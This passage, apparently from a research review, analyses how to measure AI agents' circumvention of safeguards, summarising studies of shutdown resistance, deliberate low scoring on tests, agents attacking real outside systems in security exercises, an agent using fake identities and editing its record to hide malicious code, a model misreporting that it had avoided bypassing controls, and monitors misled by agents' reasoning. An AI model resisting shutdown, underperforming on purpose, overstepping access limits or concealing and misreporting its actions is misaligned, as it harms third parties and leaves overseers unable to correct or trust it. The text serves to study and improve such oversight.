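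Ambiguous instructions could therefore explain the behaviour without self-preservation, but they do not make it any less targeted. A model that disables a shutdown script because it thinks the user wants the answers first has disabled the script as a means of providing them. Google DeepMind classifies the behaviour as "accident risk" because neither the user nor the model intended harm. This classification is about blame, so an accident in this sense can still be a targeted circumvention.

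Palisade's researchers largely agreed about the motive. One of them replied that they had never attributed the resistance to a general wish to survive, and that it came largely from a drive to complete tasks. The researcher added that telling models that shutdown took precedence had not eliminated resistance in every model they tested. Google DeepMind confirmed that Palisade's clarified wording worked less well than its own.

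How much the clarification shows remains in dispute. A reader of the DeepMind post argued that the models still recognise shutdown as an obstacle to their goals, and that explicit instructions merely outweigh this for now. Designers could not write such an instruction for every harmful action that might help an agent. One of the post's authors replied that reasoning about the task at hand explains all the results, so they provide no evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. Both accept that targeted circumvention occurred, but they disagree about how far it would spread to other tasks.

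### Is the request genuine?

An agent may also ignore a stop request because it suspects a trick. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of software work and gave models a way to check whether the requests came from a trusted operator. They ran 63,000 tests on seven newer models, with the tests split equally between three collections of tasks. The models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests on the three collections. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on any collection, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

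In a smaller set of runs without the check, Qwen's rate on those tasks was 47.5%. The rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 was 0% with the check and 23.0% without it. Some of this caution is useful. When the researchers hid fake stop requests in files the models had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Qwen obeyed none.

Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the failures. In the collection based on real developers' conversations, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. The most common stated reason in these cases was that the task came first. On all three collections, models complied most often when the request said that somebody had cancelled the task. This fits a motive of finishing the task, since there is little value in finishing a cancelled one. On the developers' conversations, however, an order from a human overseer worked almost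 as well, with a failure rate of 0.4% compared with 0.3% for a cancellation.

These tests measure whether an agent obeys a request, but they don't measure whether it tampers with the mechanism behind the request. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending a request would count as fully compliant. Many failures are also hard to classify. On a collection of coding problems, the model stated no justification for 52.1% of its failures. Such a failure was incidental if the model overlooked the request, but targeted if it carried on because stopping would leave the work unfinished.

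### What changing one fact can hide

In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) draw on more than 20 of their own test environments. They recommend realistic environments where the model's behaviour is surprising and has several plausible causes, the user's wishes are clear, and nothing nudges the model towards misbehaviour. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues followed these principles.

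One case shows why a test needs to make the user's wishes clear. DeepSeek R1 took an arithmetic test after reading that a score above 50% would lead to retraining instead of deployment. It scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could get nearly every answer right. In its reasoning, it often quoted a sentence about determining whether it could be deployed and concluded that the user wanted a low score, so what looked like self-protection may have been an attempt to comply.

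The researchers tested two revised versions without that sentence, and the rate fell to 6.5% in one and 4.2% in the other. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6% to 0% when the changes were combined. Kroiz and colleagues conclude that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained the low scores. The evidence for this is good but not conclusive, because the revisions also made the threatened consequences less prominent, for example by marking them as a note for developers, so part of the fall could come from models paying less attention to the threat.

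Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, consider such changes by far their most effective way to test a hypothesis about motive, but acknowledge that it can be hard to know what a change has altered. They also found that some motives can hide others. Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI, had to improve a company's funding pitch and discovered that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model disclosed its concerns to the investor in 65% of runs.

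Removing the ethical content reduced this to 35%, and removing several motives together reduced it to about 3%. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden made a difference only after the researchers had removed several other motives. As with Alice's donation, removing only one reason may change nothing even when that reason mattered.

Researchers can reduce this problem by varying many factors at once. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) varied 12 factors across 23 models and 11 environments. They collected 628,653 samples of situations where a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. Six factors were "strategic," meaning they changed what the model stood to gain or lose. These explained about as much of the behaviour as the other six, which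 included the date and instructions to consult humans.

One strategic factor was whether the disapproved action would achieve its aim. This factor had only a small effect, but it should have had a large one if the models had acted mainly for results. Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as some evidence against models being strongly driven by consequences.

This is the best evidence here against treating circumvention as a calculated means to an end, and it seems to conflict with the fall from 17 to 1 in *Instrumental Choices*. The results may differ because of how easily a model could see that the action was pointless. Järviniemi and colleagues say their clues about this tended to be subtle, whereas their conflicts and threats often filled several paragraphs. In the office tasks, agents worked with tools and saw the results. A model can only respond to usefulness that it notices, so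 the two findings are compatible, but neither study measured what the models believed.

UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* suggests comparing the effects of clearer instructions and conflicting goals. If clearer instructions stop the behaviour, ambiguity is a reasonable explanation. If the behaviour becomes more common when the AI's goals conflict with the operators', it is more likely to reflect broader misalignment. Both changes had effects in the study, so neither explanation covers all the behaviour.

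### Ordinary computer use

Some tests come closer to recording both kinds of circumvention. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) examines a subset of its 108 computer tasks for harmful side effects. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, an agent incidentally exposed a secret access key by publishing a software project without realising that the key was in it.

In another task, an agent noticed that only about 398 MB of disk space remained but still downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk. The full disk comes close to a foreseen side effect, since the agent had noticed the low space beforehand.

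The developers also reviewed 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for workarounds the agents used to complete tasks. The agents bypassed the user interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%. They worked around these obstacles deliberately, but an awkward interface is a safeguard only if someone put it there to limit the agent.

Tests of harm also need to measure how often agents cause it without special pressure. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes a method that alters harmless computer tasks until an agent does something unsafe. To check that the alteration was responsible for the unsafe behavior, the researchers ran each original task five times with Claude 4.5 Haiku and kept only tasks with no unsafe run. This removes tasks with frequent accidents, but a task with a 10% accident rate would still pass 59% of the time.

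*SEAM* (2026) uses matched tasks to study harm that nobody requested. Its hazards, such as allergies and medication interactions, become visible only when the agent combines two facts that are harmless on their own. Each task has a matching version without the hazard, which helps distinguish an agent that avoids the hazard from one that can't do the task at all. The same kind of control would suit tests of incidental damage to safeguards, where an agent can also look careful because it accomplishes very little.

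### Why the rates can't be compared

The published percentages cover different behaviour in different situations.

| Study | What counts | Situation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | A designated shortcut | 1,680 runs, most with a working official route | 5.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Anything except immediate compliance | 1,000 runs with no advance instruction | 93% |
| Biyani and colleagues | Failing to stop on request | 21,000 tests per collection, with a way to verify the request | 0.8% to 3.6% |
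| *OSWorld 2.0* | Bypassing the visible interface | 216 runs of long computer tasks | About 33% |

Ranking these results would compare the definitions as much as the agents. For example, an attempt to save work before shutdown counts in the second row but would not count as a shortcut in the first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues likewise reject a direct comparison between their rates and those of Mia Hopman and colleagues, who studied *scheming* in realistic settings in 2026. Hopman's team counted cases in which an agent covertly pursued goals that nobody had given it. An agent that openly spends another team's credits to finish its assigned task would count in *Instrumental Choices* but would not count as scheming in Hopman's study.

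Hopman and colleagues found low rates of scheming in realistic conditions, but the rates depended heavily on whether the prompt encouraged the agent to act independently. *SchemeArena* (2026) handles such differences by testing separately when agents scheme voluntarily and whether they can scheme successfully with guidance. A single percentage that combined the two results would depend on how many runs included guidance.

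Absolute rates also depend on how hard researchers looked. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no disapproved behaviour in their first environments and had to modify them until some appeared. Such modifications can bias even a matched test. If researchers adjust a version with a threat until the model misbehaves, and then remove the threat, the rate will probably fall partly because they selected the first version for its unusually high rate. The team reduced this bias by trying their adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of factors and models.

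Changes within a study are therefore more informative than its overall rate. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend measuring them as changes in odds, since a rise from 1% to 5% is much more significant than one from 50% to 54%. In *Instrumental Choices*, blocking the official route raised the odds of a shortcut from 4:206 to 37:173, a factor of about 11. That figure is specific to the seven tasks and ten models tested.

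### Scoring both kinds in one test

A test could measure both incidental and targeted circumvention by independently varying whether the safeguard would stop the agent from finishing and whether the safeguard lies in the way of the task. Suppose an agent works on a computer with a monitoring program, and researchers run each of the four combinations 200 times. The invented counts show how many runs end with the monitor no longer working.

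| | Monitor out of the way | Monitor in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor would not stop the agent | 2 | 24 |
| Monitor would stop the agent | 30 | 52 |

Putting the monitor in the way adds 22 failures in both rows, which indicates incidental damage. Making it binding adds 28 in both columns, which indicates targeting. A scorer that looked only for deliberate shortcuts would miss most of the incidental damage. But these differences don't classify individual runs. If an agent breaks the monitor both because it is in the way and because it is binding, the full guarantee test counts the run as targeted, but the run adds nothing to the 28 if the agent would also have broken a monitor that wasn't binding.

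For each run, the researchers would record whether the agent finished, what it had read about the monitor before breaking it, and whether it had a permitted way to report an obstacle. Knowing what the agent had read helps to separate damage it foresaw from damage it couldn't have predicted. The researchers would also have to trigger the monitor themselves at the end to check that it still works, because an agent's own account is unreliable. In one of the office tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro disabled a shutdown control, tried to restore it, and then reported that it had avoided bypassing such controls.

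## Incident reports and log counts

Companies seldom have matched versions of their agents' everyday tasks. They have logs, which they search for misconduct, and reports on the cases they find. Any rate calculated from these records depends on what counts as a case and which runs go into the denominator.

### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. All four happened in security exercises where a model had to retrieve a secret, called a flag, from a practice network. Each prompt included a statement that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

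Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on July 30. In August, staff came across some transcripts the search had missed, in which models also had internet access, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, leaving 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review in the second. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

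The four incidents involved seven runs, because four of the runs attacked the same company. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1.5 in 100 million. The first search found six of the seven runs. Six in 141,000 is about 4 in 100,000, a rate nearly 3,000 times higher.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted scope. The table shows how many of 150 runs included at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system.

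| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |

Most of the 481 million transcripts gave a model little opportunity to attack an outside system. Every run of the simulation gave it one, and an automated auditor was also trying to draw out bad behaviour. The same model can therefore have a very low rate of harm across the transcripts and a very high one in the simulation. For example, if 10 transcripts in 10 million give a model such an opportunity and it does harm in 8 of them, its rate is 80% in those situations and 0.00008% overall. Predicting harm in ordinary use would require knowing how often such opportunities arise there, and Anthropic says it doesn't know.

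The large search also covered only one kind of misconduct, so the four incidents are not a count of circumvented safeguards. For example, if an agent deleted an audit log inside a properly sealed test environment, its transcript might show no sign of internet access, and the first stage would miss it.

Finding all four known incidents again is only partly reassuring. A search with an independent 47% chance of catching each such case would still have about a 5% chance of catching all four.

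### Rerunning the incidents

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models repeatedly wrote that the outside systems were simulated, and Anthropic concluded that they attacked because they believed this. In September, it withdrew that diagnosis and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said.

Part of the new evidence came from *resampling*, which means changing one fact in a model's transcript and rerunning the model from that point to see whether its actions change. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic went back to the point where the model was about to commit to this plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about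 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, the same share as without the added signs.

Only an unambiguous statement stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. When Anthropic added a line saying that the system was live on the public internet, the model never used that route in reruns, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

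A reminder of which systems were in scope also worked, but its effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its turn, and in 40% when three of its own turns came in between.

The facts were different for Opus 4.7, which had mistaken a real company for the fictional one in its exercise because their names were nearly identical. It recognised that the company's website was real but assumed the site was part of the exercise. Anthropic changed the evidence in three ways.

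| What Opus 4.7 saw | Reruns in which it engaged with the real system |
|---|---|
| Original transcript | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Nearly all of the remaining 23% only read pages or data. Evidence that the attack was unauthorised had a large effect, while more evidence that the company was real had none, as we would expect, since the model already believed it. A single explanation for both models, such as "they thought it was a game", would not have accounted for this.

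In a third incident, an unreleased research model broke into an outside system, then stopped after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop is weak evidence of good judgment. The model always backed off when Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that the situation was real.

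A neutral insertion raised the rate to 14%, so some of the effect may come simply from interrupting the model's reasoning. Resampling is also limited because the rerun model continues a transcript that may already contain bad conduct, and because the inserted evidence may not look natural. Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single rate.

### Which safeguard, and why

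The incidents involved several safeguards, and each needs its own classification. A configuration error had already broken the test environment's isolation when the models found the open connection, so no agent chose that failure.

The outside systems had their own access controls, and the models' circumvention of these was targeted. The models broke in because they expected to find the flag or a way to reach it. Anthropic reran the exercise in which the research model's assigned target had gone offline, starting from the point where the model discovered this and adding a permitted way to end the task without penalty. The model gave up within four turns every time, which suggests that it had broken into other systems only in order to finish the task. An early version of Opus 4.6, which caused the fourth incident, tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented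 it from doing so.

The harm to the owners of those systems was a side effect, since it did not help the models get the flag. It is harder to establish whether the models foresaw the harm. Anthropic calls the conduct reckless, meaning the models kept trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. That description fits the evidence better than "accident" or "attack on the owners", and it matches the House of Lords' distinction between recklessness and intention.

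Anthropic's other finding, biased reasoning, is harder to classify. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion for only 1% of its actions. Any reluctance a model has to attack real systems is a kind of safeguard, and deciding that everything is simulated removes it.

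This would be targeted circumvention if the model had adopted the belief in order to continue. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and only weak hints of hidden doubt when it inspected the model's internal state. Training can also produce a bias that serves a task without the agent having chosen it. On present evidence, it is better to record biased reasoning separately than to count it as a deliberate step.

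The same reasoning can make a monitor ineffective. When Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it classified the activity as permitted based on the model's written reasoning. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. As far as anyone knows, Mythos 5 was not writing to deceive a monitor, so a failure of this kind would be incidental, though still serious.

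Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in any of the four incidents. But the models were running without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, so they had less to evade. In a few reruns, Anthropic added the classifier that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product. Mythos 5 often tried to get around the blocks with similar actions, though Anthropic saw only simple variations and expects the classifier would mostly have stopped it. The *pV* > *c* condition predicts this, because an agent has no reason to circumvent a safeguard that never obstructs it.

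### The UK institute's tests

A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did involve concealment. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security exercise in which agents had open internet access and the developers' filters were switched off, both standard in the institute's security testing. One agent, running Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a human maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

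The maintainer's review was a binding safeguard for this plan, and the fake identities were meant to get past it. The attempt was therefore targeted, even though the agent's aim was still to solve the exercise.

AISI's figures give several different rates for the same episode.

| Runs counted | With unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
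| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| The other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |

The ten runs contained 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. AISI stresses that most of these actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so there were not 19 separate incidents. An observer could thus report the same events as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 23, 2026) uses the rate of 9 in 43. That is the most useful of these rates for judging Mythos 5, but the nine cases were not independent choices. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI notes that this can't explain every case, because agents sometimes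 acted the same way when they had what they needed for the intended solution.

### Knowing and doing

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) applied resampling to the institute's most serious transcript. Long tasks overflow a model's working memory, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers edited the summary to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated results, or asked it about the situation.

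After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. When left to continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section headed "do not attack" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

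These answers show that the models could foresee the harm, but not that they had it in mind while working. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs where it attacked included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In at least some of those runs, the harm was plausibly a foreseen side effect. In the runs without such reasoning, the model may never have considered the harm.

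Both Anthropic and the institute conclude that the models' reasoning was biased. Järviniemi and colleagues found that every clearly invalid argument they identified supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would also have supported the opposite view. For example, models treated a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such tools.

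### Two simulations, two rates

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to see how often the models would try to deliver malicious code to an unrelated party. Four of the eight also appear in Anthropic's simulation.

| Model | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (UK institute) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
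| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Both simulations rank Mythos 5 far above the other three models, but for Mythos 5.1 the two rates differ by a factor of about 100, partly because the thresholds differ. Faking an identity is enough to count in Anthropic's column, while the institute's column includes only the last of five stages. The scenarios also differ, which may explain some of the gap.

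Models can also have the same low rate for different reasons. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 0% in the institute's test. Opus 5.5's stated reasons for not attacking were mainly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier.

Newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but this may overstate how often it would do so if it thought the results of its actions were real, because it stated in 89% of runs that they were fabricated.

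### Smaller workarounds

The September search reported only cases of similar or worse severity, so it would not have listed milder misconduct. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described some milder cases in four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in Claude's tool for fetching web pages.

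The last two categories are targeted, because an agent chooses a workaround to get past a restriction. Submitting a form may not involve any safeguard. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact. The list gives no rate, because a category can contain any number of cases. The headline of Rijo (2026), *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, could lead readers to think there were only four cases.

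Automated monitoring found that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the model. A completion is usually a single response, and an agent may produce thousands of them in one task. The incident with the malicious package lasted 1,881 actions. If each action had an independent 0.01% chance of circumventing a restriction, about 17% of runs that long would include at least one circumvention.

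Real cases probably cluster within runs, since an agent that gets around one restriction may then get around several more. If so, the share of affected runs would be lower than 17%. The rate also depends on how the monitor defines a restriction and whether it checks for intent. A monitor that flags only deliberate workarounds would not count an agent that accidentally deletes a permission file.

The same summary reports destructive behaviour by Mythos Preview in 18% to 25% of certain coding tests in which the researchers wrote the opening of the transcript. The two results don't conflict, because destruction and circumvention are different behaviours, but anyone looking for a single figure for how often the model misbehaves could choose either.

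### METR's catalogue

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, lists 44 cases from several companies in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In each case, an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). The tiers in both scores reflect how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent.

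Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both overreach and deception, and 5 include steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

The catalogue's entry rule excludes accidents. An agent that fills a disk and thereby stops the audit log qualifies only if it knew it was acting against the user's wishes. An agent that foresaw the damage and went ahead might qualify. We can't use the catalogue to estimate what share of circumvention is targeted, because METR removed most of the incidental cases before counting.

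The sources add further selection:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, and chose the 18 that seemed the most interesting. The 21 incidents from Anthropic make up nearly half the catalogue, but this mostly reflects how much Anthropic publishes. A company that published nothing would have no incidents in the public part of the list, no matter how its agents behaved. METR leaves out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour, so the cases in the catalogue are more natural than those in the simulations above. However, nobody knows how many runs they came from.

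### Cases that leave no record

METR's finding about monitors and logs needs to be interpreted carefully, because an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue. Any list of known incidents will therefore tend to contain failed or half-hearted concealment. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

The record of incidents also depends on where companies look. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The company had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Security tests are also unusually likely to produce this behaviour, because they favour agents that persist and find ways around obstacles,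 and evaluators run them many thousands of times. Known incidents are concentrated in these tests partly because of the tests themselves and partly because of the attention they received after July.

Monitors that read an agent's reasoning can also bias counts toward circumventions the agent noticed. Anthropic found that its offline monitor would have caught the research model's break-in, but probably only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it. A monitor may find the plan for a deliberate circumvention in the transcript, unless the agent conceals it, but an agent that breaks a log without noticing writes nothing about it.

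Suppose agents break 100 safeguards by accident and 20 on purpose. Reviewers search for signs of intent and find 10 of the accidents and 15 of the deliberate cases. Targeted circumvention then makes up 60% of the record, although its true share is 17%. If the agents concealed the deliberate cases well and reviewers found only one of them, along with the same 10 accidents, the recorded share would be 9%.

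Operators could avoid much of this bias by choosing runs at random and testing every safeguard at the end of each. Investigators could then repeat the runs in which a safeguard broke to find out why.
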